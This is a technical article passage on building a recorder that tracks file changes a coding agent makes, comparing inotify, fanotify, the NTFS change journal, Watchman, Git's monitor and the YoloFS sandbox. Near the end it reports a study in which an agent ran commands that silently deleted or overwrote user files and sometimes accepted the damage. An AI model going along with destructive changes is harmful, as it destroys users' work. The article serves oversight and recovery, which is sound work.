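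With watch 1 on `shop` and watch 3 on `images`, inotify reports the following, apart from attribute changes:

```
wd 1  IN_MODIFY            settings.ini
wd 1  IN_CLOSE_WRITE       settings.ini
wd 1  IN_MODIFY            server.log
wd 1  IN_CLOSE_WRITE       server.log
wd 1  IN_MODIFY            stock.dat
wd 1  IN_CLOSE_WRITE       stock.dat
wd 3  IN_DELETE            001.jpg
      (199 more deletions)
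wd 3  IN_DELETE_SELF
wd 3  IN_IGNORED
wd 1  IN_DELETE, IN_ISDIR  images
```

Apart from the names, the events for the first three files are identical. fanotify reports the same kinds of event and adds file handles. On Ana's Windows machine, equivalent commands would add roughly these records to the journal:

```
settings.ini  DATA_TRUNCATION
settings.ini  DATA_TRUNCATION, CLOSE
server.log    DATA_TRUNCATION
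server.log    DATA_TRUNCATION, CLOSE
stock.dat     DATA_OVERWRITE
stock.dat     DATA_OVERWRITE, CLOSE
001.jpg       FILE_DELETE, CLOSE
              (199 more deletions)
images        FILE_DELETE, CLOSE
```

The table shows what a reader could conclude from each feed:

| What the script did | inotify | fanotify | Change journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emptied `settings.ini` | A modification | A modification | A truncation |
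| Cut `server.log` to 100 bytes | A modification | A modification | A truncation |
| Overwrote `stock.dat` | A modification | A modification | An overwrite |
| Deleted `images` | 201 deletions | 201 deletions | 201 deletions |

The journal distinguishes everything except the first two. Its records have no field for a file's size, so losing all of an 800-byte file looks the same as losing 4,900 bytes of a log. The recorder can look up the current sizes after the command, but it needs an earlier listing to know the previous sizes.

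### What Linux counts as a modification

According to its source code, the Linux kernel raises the same internal event, `FS_MODIFY`, when a program writes to a file and when it sets the file's size, so a recorder can't distinguish a truncation from a write.

The kernel also raises `IN_MODIFY` when a program sets a file's modification time without its access time, as `touch -m` does. An `IN_MODIFY` event for `stock.dat` could therefore mean that the script destroyed the data or changed only the date. The USN journal would show the date change as `BASIC_INFO_CHANGE`.

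The `fallocate` call is a third source of modify events. It reserves disk space for a file or, in another mode, replaces part of the file with zeros. According to a comment in the Linux kernel's *linux/fs/open.c*, a successful call always produces an event, even when the file's size stays the same.

GNU `truncate` opens the log, shortens it and closes it, which produces the `IN_CLOSE_WRITE` event above. A program can also truncate a file without opening it. Python's `os.truncate("server.log", 100)` passes the path to the kernel, so inotify reports `IN_MODIFY` but no `IN_CLOSE_WRITE`. A recorder that requests only close events, to avoid the many modify events during long writes, would miss this truncation.

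### What the journal's flags leave open

NTFS's separate flags are useful for finding damage. For example, a `DATA_TRUNCATION` flag is worth checking if it appears on a source file that the agent had no reason to shorten. But the flags show how a program changed a file, and different methods can have the same result. If a program empties `stock.dat` and then writes 4,096 new bytes, the file's final length is unchanged, as it was with `dd`, but the journal shows a truncation and an extension instead of an overwrite.

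The same flags can also hide different amounts of damage. Compare two scripts that change `server.log`:

| Script | Flags, in order | What remains of the old log |
|---|---|---|
| Empties the log, then writes new lines | `DATA_TRUNCATION`, `DATA_EXTEND` | Nothing |
| Cuts the log to 100 bytes, then appends new lines | `DATA_TRUNCATION`, `DATA_EXTEND` | The first 100 bytes |

Because flags accumulate until the file closes, a second truncation during the same period of use would leave no trace either.

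### Losing one name or the last one

If the agent deletes both `data/prices.csv`, which has a second name in `archive`, and `notes.txt`, which has no other name, only the data of `notes.txt` is lost. The feeds differ in how clearly they show this:

| Feed | `rm data/prices.csv` | `rm notes.txt` |
|---|---|---|
| inotify watch on the directory | `IN_DELETE` | `IN_DELETE` |
| inotify watch on the file itself | `IN_ATTRIB` | `IN_ATTRIB`, `IN_DELETE_SELF`, `IN_IGNORED` |
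| fanotify filesystem mark | `FAN_DELETE`, `FAN_ATTRIB` | `FAN_DELETE`, `FAN_ATTRIB`, `FAN_DELETE_SELF` |
| Change journal | `HARD_LINK_CHANGE`, `CLOSE` | `FILE_DELETE`, `CLOSE` |

The second row follows a worked example in the Linux man-pages. `IN_ATTRIB` appears in both columns because each deletion changes the file's link count. With only directory watches, the two deletions look the same. The fanotify mark has to include `FAN_DELETE_SELF` to distinguish them.

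A fanotify recorder can also test whether a deleted file still exists by passing the file handle from the deletion event to `open_by_handle_at`. The call succeeds for the price list, so the recorder can copy the contents at once. The call for `notes.txt` fails with `ESTALE`, which an example program in the Linux man-pages treats as a sign that the file is gone.

### A deleted file that is still open

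Suppose Ana's web server has `server.log` open when the agent runs `rm server.log`. The name disappears and `IN_DELETE` arrives, but the server can go on writing to the file. `IN_DELETE_SELF` doesn't follow until the server closes it. During that time the log is recoverable. If the server is process 5200 and uses descriptor 7 for the log, Ana can copy the contents, provided she has permission to inspect the process:

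```
cp /proc/5200/fd/7 recovered.log
```

A long gap between `FAN_DELETE` and `FAN_DELETE_SELF` is therefore a reason to act quickly, before someone restarts the server.

By default, an inotify watch on a directory keeps reporting changes to a deleted file while a program still has it open. This can mislead a reader if the agent deletes `server.log` and creates a new one, because writes to either file produce the same event, with the same watch descriptor and name. The `IN_EXCL_UNLINK` flag stops events for the deleted file, which removes the ambiguity but also hides that a program is still using it. With fanotify, the two files have different handles.

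On Windows, a program can open a file in a way that prevents others from deleting it, so the agent's command may simply fail.

### A file that comes and goes between two reads

If the recorder reads its queue once a second, a script can create `tmp.key`, fill it and delete it between two reads. Unless the queue overflowed, the events are still there, but the file is gone by the time the recorder reads them. The recorder can't get the file's size, owner or checksum, and an inotify recorder can't get its inode number either.

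The recorder may even inspect the wrong file. If the script has since created a second `tmp.key`, a recorder that opens the file by name would get the second file and log its size and checksum as those of the first. A recorder that uses fanotify handles gets an `ESTALE` error for the first file instead.

The journal's `DATA_EXTEND` flag shows that `tmp.key` once had data in it, but not how much. Reading any of the three feeds faster helps only if the recorder happens to open the file before `rm` removes its last hard link.

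### Copying a file before a program changes it

fanotify's permission events reverse the usual order. `FAN_OPEN_PERM` makes a program wait for the recorder's answer before it opens any file, whereas `FAN_OPEN_EXEC_PERM` does so only for files about to be run. It needs the same kind of separate group:

```
fd = fanotify_init(FAN_CLASS_CONTENT | FAN_CLOEXEC,
                   O_RDONLY | O_LARGEFILE)

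fanotify_mark(fd, FAN_MARK_ADD | FAN_MARK_FILESYSTEM,
              FAN_OPEN_PERM, AT_FDCWD, "/home/ana/shop")
```

When the agent's script runs `> settings.ini`, the sequence is as follows:

1. The shell asks the kernel to open the file and truncate it.
2. The kernel sends a `FAN_OPEN_PERM` event and makes the shell wait.
3. The recorder copies the 800 bytes through the file descriptor in the event. The kernel exempts this descriptor from monitoring, so reading from it causes no further events.
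4. The recorder writes the answer `FAN_ALLOW`.
5. The kernel finishes opening the file and truncates it.

The method depends on step 5 coming last, and in the Linux 6.19 source it does. The function that opens a file, `do_dentry_open`, waits for the recorder's answer before it calls the filesystem's own open code, and truncation happens after that. About a year before fanotify became available, the kernel developer Viro (2009), in *O_TRUNC open shouldn't fail after file truncation*, moved truncation to after the open has succeeded, so that a program could no longer empty a file and then fail to open it.

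Some network filesystems may be an exception, because they can open a file on the server before they run `do_dentry_open`, and the server may already have truncated the file by then. A test on a scratch file would show whether a particular filesystem does this.

Goldstein (2024), in *fsnotify*, proposed a second permission event on open, which the kernel would send after truncating the file so that a storage service could fill in its contents. An event at that point would come too late for a monitor to save the old contents. Torvalds objected that the kernel can't refuse permission after it has truncated the file, and called this "not a sane model". Goldstein offered to drop the patch.

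With permission events, the recorder can also save contents that a rescan could never recover. If a script writes `tmp.key` and then starts another program to upload it, that program has to open the file, and the recorder can copy the key first. If the agent edits `app.py`, runs it and restores the old text, the recorder can copy the edited version when Python opens it to run it. The recorder can also copy a file before a program changes it through a memory mapping, since the program must open the file before mapping it.

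The copy may still be imperfect, because the kernel pauses only the program that is opening the file. If Ana's server already has `server.log` open, it can write to the log while the recorder copies it.

### What it costs to hold every open

The event doesn't include the flags of the open call, so the recorder can't tell whether the program is opening the file to read it, write to it or empty it. It has to treat every open as a possible truncation. Suppose the recorder takes 0.1 milliseconds to answer each event and another millisecond to copy a small file. A build that opens files 50,000 times, one after another, would take 5 seconds longer without copying and 55 seconds longer with it.

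An ignore mask can remove most of this delay. After copying a file, the recorder adds a mask for `FAN_OPEN_PERM` on that file, and later opens don't have to wait. By default the kernel clears the mask when a program modifies the file, so the next open causes a new event and a new copy. If the 50,000 opens are of 5,000 different files that don't change, the delay falls to about 5.5 seconds. Writes through a memory mapping don't clear the mask, however, so the saved copy becomes outdated.

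The recorder should leave out `FAN_ACCESS_PERM`, which makes every read wait for the listener's response. According to the merge message for Linux 6.17, nobody uses this event in practice, and a change in that version reduces the overhead of reads when no listener has requested it.

Deadlocks are a greater danger than delays. Suppose the recorder has a single thread and keeps its copies in `/home/ana/copies`, on the filesystem it has marked:

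1. The shell tries to open `settings.ini` and waits for the recorder.
2. The recorder tries to create a file in `copies`. The kernel sends a permission event for this open too, and makes the recorder wait for an answer.
3. Only the recorder can answer, so neither program can continue. Every other program that opens a file on `/home` soon joins them.

The loop can be less direct. The recorder might send a message to a logging service and wait for a reply, while the service waits for permission to open its log. Virus scanners have repeatedly run into such loops, according to the Linux kernel log entry for a change Szeredi made in September 2025. Users blamed the kernel, and developers had to analyse memory dumps to show that it wasn't at fault. Szeredi therefore added a watchdog that prints a warning when a listener has read a permission event but hasn't answered it in time.

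An administrator sets the watchdog's time limit in `/proc/sys/fs/fanotify/watchdog_timeout`. The default is zero, which turns the watchdog off. The timing is coarse, so with a limit of 10 seconds the warning appears after 10 to 20 seconds. The warning helps someone diagnose a deadlock but doesn't end it.

Keeping the copies on a different filesystem, with no permission mark, prevents the direct loop and a rarer one that involves a filesystem freeze, which some snapshot tools request. When a program opens a file to truncate it, the kernel already holds the lock that delays a freeze. A freeze that starts at that moment has to wait for the open, and new writes have to wait for the freeze. If the recorder's copy is one of those writes, the open, the freeze and the copy are all stuck.

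If the recorder crashes, its file descriptor closes, the kernel allows all the waiting opens, and the script continues with no copies being made. The recorder should therefore log each copy it completes, so that Ana can see where protection stopped. If it runs out of space for copies, it can respond with `FAN_DENY`, so the open fails with an error. This protects the file but also blocks programs that only need to read it.

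### Operations that no permission event covers

`FAN_OPEN_PERM` can't help when a command changes or removes a file without opening it. Linux 6.14 added a second permission event, `FAN_PRE_ACCESS`, for storage services that fetch a file's contents on first use. The kernel sends it before a program reads, writes, maps or truncates a file, on filesystems that allow it, and includes the position and number of bytes. The group must have the class `FAN_CLASS_PRE_CONTENT`. Together the two events cover more, but they still leave gaps:

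| Operation | `FAN_OPEN_PERM` | `FAN_PRE_ACCESS` |
|---|---|---|
| `> settings.ini` | Yes | No |
| `truncate -s 100 server.log` | Yes | Yes |
| `os.truncate("server.log", 100)` | No | Yes |
| `dd` on `stock.dat`, as above | Yes | Yes |
| A write to a file that is already open | No | Only if the program opened it after the recorder set its mark |
| `mv draft.txt notes.txt`, replacing `notes.txt` | No | No |
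| `rm notes.txt` | No | No |

The third row applies to Linux 6.14 and later, where a change by Goldstein makes the kernel send the event before a truncation. Earlier kernels send no event before a program truncates a file by path.

The byte range in that event covers only the page around the new end of the file, because a storage service needs no more than that. With pages of 4,096 bytes, cutting `server.log` from 5,000 to 100 bytes gives a range from 0 to 4,096. Saving only this range would lose the last 904 bytes of the original, so a recorder should copy the whole file.

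`FAN_PRE_ACCESS` also slows programs more than `FAN_OPEN_PERM`, because the kernel makes a program wait at each read and write. A script that appends a thousand lines with separate writes would wait a thousand times.

The cases in the last two rows have no remedy in fanotify, because the Linux kernel source has permission hooks for opening, reading, writing, mapping and truncating, but none for deleting or renaming. The recorder can still save the old text if a command opens the file first, as `sed -i` does when it reads `prices.csv` before replacing it. But `mv` and `rm` usually don't open the files they replace or delete.

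`rm -r images` opens the directory to list its contents. If the mark includes `FAN_ONDIR`, the recorder gets a permission event and could copy all 200 photographs before answering. But `ls images` causes the same event, and a script that already knows the file names can delete them without opening the directory. To be sure of keeping the photographs, the recorder must copy them before the command starts.

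## Combining a feed with a saved copy of the workspace

A copy made before the command holds the old contents of the files, which the feeds lack. A recorder that has both can use the feed to decide which files to examine and the copy to find out what changed in them.

### The procedure

The order of the steps matters:

1. Start the feed. From now on every change the feed covers leaves an event. On Windows the journal is already running, so the recorder only saves its identifier and `NextUsn`.
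2. Take the baseline. The recorder copies every file and lists each entry's type, inode number, size, permissions and checksum. The agent must not be able to write to the copy. Hard links won't do, because they share the original's inode and an edit in place would change both.
3. Create a marker file in the workspace and wait for its event. Then copy again any file that earlier events name, since someone may have saved it while the recorder was copying. Repeat this until no such events remain.
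4. Run the command and wait for all its processes to exit. Otherwise a background job could change a file after the recorder has compared it.
5. Create a second marker file and wait for its event, because the command's last events may still be in the queue.
6. List the paths touched. The list needs both names of every rename, the contents of any directory that arrived from outside, and the other names of any file with several hard links.
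7. Compare those paths with the baseline. Some won't differ, for example because a program opened a file and wrote nothing.
8. Compare the whole workspace if there was any sign of loss, such as an overflow event, a directory without a watch, a failed journal read or a marker that never arrived.

Afterwards the recorder adds the new versions of the changed files to the baseline and keeps the old ones. The feed stays on, so the next command can begin at step 3.

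Here is what happens if the recorder takes the baseline first and starts the feed second:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The recorder copies `app.py` |
| 10:03:00 | Ana saves a new version of `app.py` |
| 10:06:30 | The recorder finishes copying and starts the feed |
| 10:07:00 | The agent runs a command that leaves `app.py` alone |

The recorder receives no event for `app.py`, so it never compares the file, and the baseline keeps the outdated version. An hour later the agent changes one line of the file. The comparison then shows Ana's edits and the agent's together, and if Ana restores the file from the baseline, she loses her work. If the feed starts first, her save at 10:03 produces an event, and step 3 replaces the old copy. This order is safer but makes a few unnecessary copies.

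### Waiting for a marker file

Watchman, an open-source file-watching service from Facebook, uses the same method for every query. It creates a temporary file with a unique name in a directory it watches, and answers only after the event for that file has arrived. Watchman's *Query Synchronization* calls this file a cookie, which is unrelated to the cookie number in an inotify rename. Inotify delivers events in order, so by then Watchman has processed every earlier change. Changes made after the query starts may or may not be in the answer.

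Watchman fell behind and often returned outdated results when developers ran 16 or more tests in parallel from the test suite of Mercurial, a version control system. According to Watchman's documentation, the marker files fixed this.

A directory scan can break the guarantee. Suppose the recorder scans another directory and finds the marker there while events about `data` are still in the queue. If it accepted that as the signal, it would stop before reading those events. On Linux, Watchman therefore counts a marker only when the kernel reports it in an event, except during a first or repeated crawl of the whole tree.

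The marker's event can get lost if the queue is full, so the wait needs a time limit. A recorder that reaches the limit should go to step 8. The marker should be in a directory that the command is unlikely to delete. Watchman uses `.git` or its equivalent where possible, which keeps the file out of version control.

A Windows recorder that reads the journal doesn't need a marker, because the second `NextUsn` already gives the end of the period. A marker is unreliable on macOS, which doesn't guarantee the order of events. Watchman's developers saw events from a large `git checkout` arrive after the marker's event when the system was under heavy load. The workaround is to wait until no events have arrived for a set time.

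### Comparing 40 files instead of 50,000

Suppose the workspace has 50,000 files and a command touches 40 of them. GitHub's *Improve Git monorepo performance with a file system monitor* (2022) has measurements from a Windows laptop that give an idea of the saving. For the 393,000 files of the Chromium browser's source code, reading each file's modification time took 26.9 seconds, and reading and hashing all the contents took 3,072 seconds. That is 0.068 and 7.8 milliseconds per file:

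| Check | 50,000 files | 40 files |
|---|---|---|
| Read the modification times | 3.4 s | 0.003 s |
| Read and hash the contents | 391 s | 0.3 s |

The feed makes either check 1,250 times faster. In a session of 200 such commands, hashing everything after each one would take almost 22 hours. Hashing only the touched files takes about a minute in total, and one full comparison at the end adds six and a half minutes.

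Other machines may be much faster. Canva's *We put half a million files in one git repository* reports that `git status` takes 10 seconds on average on a new clone of that repository. The command mostly compares file metadata, not contents. Dropbox found that its running time grew in proportion to the number of files, so at Canva's rate, 50,000 files would take one second.

Ana can do without the feed if a full comparison is quick and she needs only the net result. In two seconds per command, the laptop could hash about 250 files, and a machine that needs 0.1 milliseconds for each small file could hash 20,000. For a small project, two listings with checksums are simpler than a feed and can't overflow. But they don't show `tmp.key`, the order of the changes or the process that made them.

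A faster full check suits larger projects. For each tracked file, Git's index stores the inode number, size, owner, modification time and change time (when the inode last changed). A recorder can store the same details, compare them for all 50,000 files, and hash only the files where something differs. The change time matters most because Linux has no call that lets programs set it, while they can set the modification time. On Windows, the USN that NTFS stores with each file can replace the change time.

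This check takes one to three seconds per command, which is fast enough to run alongside the feed. It can also catch changes that the feed misses without warning, such as writes through a memory mapping, because Linux normally updates a file's times for those too. A sensible routine is to hash the touched files and check every file's details after each command, then hash the whole workspace once at the end of the session.

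### Watchman's clock

Watchman keeps an up-to-date list of the files in a directory tree, which clients can query for changes. Each response includes a clock value such as `c:80616:59`. The client sends this value with its next query and gets only the files that have changed since. Watchman's *Clockspec* warns that querying by ordinary timestamp can cause race conditions.

For each file, Watchman stores the clock values at which it first observed the file and last observed a change to it. In an example from Watchman, these values are 1 and 39 for `argv.c`. A client that last queried at 30 would receive the file as changed but not new, while one that last queried at 45 would not receive it at all. Deleted files appear with the field `exists` set to false.

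If the kernel's queue overflows, Watchman crawls the whole tree again. If the client's clock value came from an earlier Watchman process, Watchman can't work out what has changed since. According to Watchman's *file query*, it then treats the query as a fresh instance. The answer contains the field `is_fresh_instance`, and the client should discard its previous state and start again from the files listed.

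Watchman's *since* explains that a fresh-instance answer lists only files that exist, so deletions are missing from it. A recorder can find them only by comparing the answer with its baseline. If the baseline has 50,000 files and the answer lists 49,998 of them, the other two were deleted.

### Git's built-in monitor

Git has its own monitor, which serves commands such as `git status`. It came to Windows and macOS in Git 2.37, and GitHub measured a drop from 17.6 to 0.8 seconds for `git status` on the Chromium files. The monitor's equivalent of a clock value is a token, which contains a position in the sequence of changes and identifies the monitor process and its latest synchronisation with the filesystem. If the process or the synchronisation has changed, the monitor has Git treat everything as changed and do a normal scan, after which the next command is fast again.

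Git's monitor also creates marker files inside `.git` and waits for their events. According to Willford, Schindelin and Hostetler in *fsmonitor--daemon*, it does this so that the client gets its answer only after the kernel has delivered any backlog of events.

Linux support arrived in June 2026, according to GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.55.0?* (2026). The developers chose inotify because fanotify needs elevated privileges, at least for marks on a whole filesystem. Tarjan posted a late version of the code in April (*fsmonitor*, 2026). That version follows the order of the procedure above, setting a watch on every directory before it accepts any queries. When a directory appears, the code adds watches inside it and reports every file found there as changed.

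Tarjan's monitor shuts down instead of trying to repair a gap. It does this if the queue overflows, if the filesystem is unmounted, or if the second half of a directory's rename hasn't arrived within a second or two. According to Git's manual, the next command that needs the monitor starts it again. The old token doesn't match the new process, so Git scans everything. This is a good model for a recorder's step 8, although a recorder should save its unread events before it restarts.

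However, Git's monitor isn't a ready-made record of an agent's actions. `git status` compares files with Git's index, not with their state just before the command, so Ana's own uncommitted edits appear beside the agent's. By default, it also leaves out ignored files. The agent can change the index with `git add` or delete `.git`. Tarjan's April version also doesn't request close events, which are the only sign inotify gives of a change made solely through a memory mapping. Git would go on treating a file changed this way as unchanged.

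### Agent tools built on watchers and snapshots

Some recorders are built specifically for coding agents. One of them, agent-spy, shows file changes in a terminal while the agent works. It combines a recursive watcher with saved versions of the files, so if the agent edits `app.py` three times, the user sees three separate diffs (line-by-line comparisons) instead of one.

Its defaults suit live viewing better than a complete record. It combines events that arrive within 500 milliseconds of each other, so several quick edits can appear as one. It leaves out `node_modules`, `build`, `package-lock.json` and anything in the project's `.gitignore` file. The first time it sees a change to a tracked file, it compares the file with the last commit. If Ana had edited `app.py` without committing, the agent's first diff would include her edits, again because the baseline is outdated.

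The other approach is to take snapshots at intervals. flightrec saves the contents of files, identifies each version by its SHA-256 checksum, and compares each snapshot with the previous one. It can also use a language model to describe the changes. Event watching was still on its list of unfinished features in version 0.2.2. The starter configuration takes a snapshot every 60 seconds, so a file created at a random time and deleted 5 seconds later has about an 8% chance of being in one.

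Its starter configuration covers only files ending in `.md`, `.rs`, `.toml` and `.json`, although its documentation describes a record of what the agent "actually did". Ana would have to extend that list to include her files from the earlier examples (`app.py`, `notes.txt`, `prices.csv` and the photographs). She could also have the harness run `flightrec watch --once` before and after each command, so that each comparison corresponds to one command.

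fsmon, the fanotify monitor that records processes, keeps no file contents and would need a separate baseline. By default, fsmon also leaves out modify events and relies on close events for writes. It would therefore miss a script that truncates `server.log` by its path, unless the user adds the modify event or selects all event types.

### Holding changes back until the user approves

A feed and a baseline let Ana repair damage after it happens. YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built, keeps the agent's changes away from her files until she accepts them. It is a layer between the agent's commands and the existing filesystem, with three main parts:

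- A store holds the contents of files that the agent has created or changed. When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file into the store first.
- A table in memory gives the agent its view of the files. For each path that has changed, it points to a file in the store, to a file somewhere on the original filesystem, or to nothing.
- A journal lists every change to the table.

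When the agent runs `rm -r images`, YoloFS marks the path as absent and leaves the 200 photographs where they are. A rename changes only the table, so YoloFS doesn't copy the file, even if it is large.

After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. At the end, Ana reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them, which the agent can't do. YoloFS also prompts her before a command reads sensitive files, because restoring a snapshot can't undo a leak.

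To test this, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage. For example, one formatter deletes documentation, and one packaging command deletes the source code. The destructive code is visible in a single script in three tasks, behind a Makefile or a chain of scripts in five, and in a compiled program without source code in three. The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and did not tell it to look for destructive changes.

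| | Without YoloFS | With YoloFS |
|---|---|---|
| The agent noticed the damage and undid it | 0 | 8 |
| The agent accepted the damage, but the user could still reject it | 0 | 3 |
| The agent asked the user before running the command | 1 | 0 |
| The damage reached the user's files | 10 | 0 |

In the three tasks where the agent accepted the damage, the changes seemed to fit the request. In one, a deployment script copied `src` to another directory and then deleted the original, and the agent took this as normal. In the other two, commands overwrote configuration files. A list of changed files therefore doesn't replace Ana's own review.

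The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short. An agent could more easily overlook one bad deletion when a large build changes thousands of files. Still, the eight corrections suggest that harnesses should show agents such a list after every command. A feed with a baseline can produce the same list, and the saved copy makes it possible to undo changes.

YoloFS also avoids several weaknesses of a feed. It has no event queue to overflow, it keeps the old version of a file before any program can write to it, and only the agent's commands use its view of the files. In a test of reading and writing, Zhong and colleagues measured throughput within 2% of the ordinary Ext4 filesystem. But YoloFS needs its own kernel code, which supports Linux 6.8 and 7.0, so it doesn't help on Ana's Windows machine. The agent's work also doesn't reach her editor and build server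 until she commits it, and if she has edited the same file in the meantime, someone has to merge the two versions.

### An acceptance test

Before relying on a recorder, Ana can test it with changes she already knows. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the same workspace. A script makes the changes and logs each one, while a second process, outside the agent's control group, plays the part of Ana's editor. These cases cover the main faults from earlier sections:

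| Change | What a correct record contains |
|---|---|
| Create `build/a/b`, and at once write a file there and delete it | Both the creation and the deletion |
| Rename `data` to `input`, then edit `prices.csv` in it | An edit to `input/prices.csv` |
| Write to the price list through `archive/prices-2025.csv` | A change to the file in the workspace |
| Replace `notes.txt` with `mv draft.txt notes.txt` | The loss of the old `notes.txt` |
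| Truncate `server.log` by its path | A change to the log |
| Write to `stock.dat` through a memory mapping | A change to the data |
| Leave a job running that writes `report.csv` later | A new file from the agent |
| Edit `app.py` from the second process | A change that is not the agent's |

After the run, a separate program compares the whole workspace with the original copy, including checksums, permissions and inode numbers. This comparison is the truth about the final state. For files that came and went, the truth is the script's log. Ana then counts three kinds of error:

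- A missed change is in the comparison or the script's log, but not in the record.
- A misnamed change is in the record under a path that was wrong at the time.
- A misattributed change is in the record under the wrong author.

A recorder that passes on an idle machine may fail on a busy one, as Watchman did with the Mercurial tests. The test should run again while another program creates and deletes files as fast as it can. One run should also force an overflow, which Ana can do on Linux by suspending the recorder with `kill -STOP`, making well over 16,384 separate changes, and resuming it with `kill -CONT`.

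The overflow run needs a different standard. The recorder should report the gap, compare the whole workspace with the saved copy, and find every change that remains in the files. Missing a short-lived file is acceptable in a period the recorder has marked as incomplete, but missing any change in a period it has marked as complete is a failure.

It also takes many runs to show that a fault is rare. Lost events come in clusters, so the number of runs with any error is more useful than the total number of errors. If the true rate of bad runs is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 20 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To bring that upper limit below 1%, Ana needs about 300 clean runs, which a script can do overnight if each takes a minute and a half.
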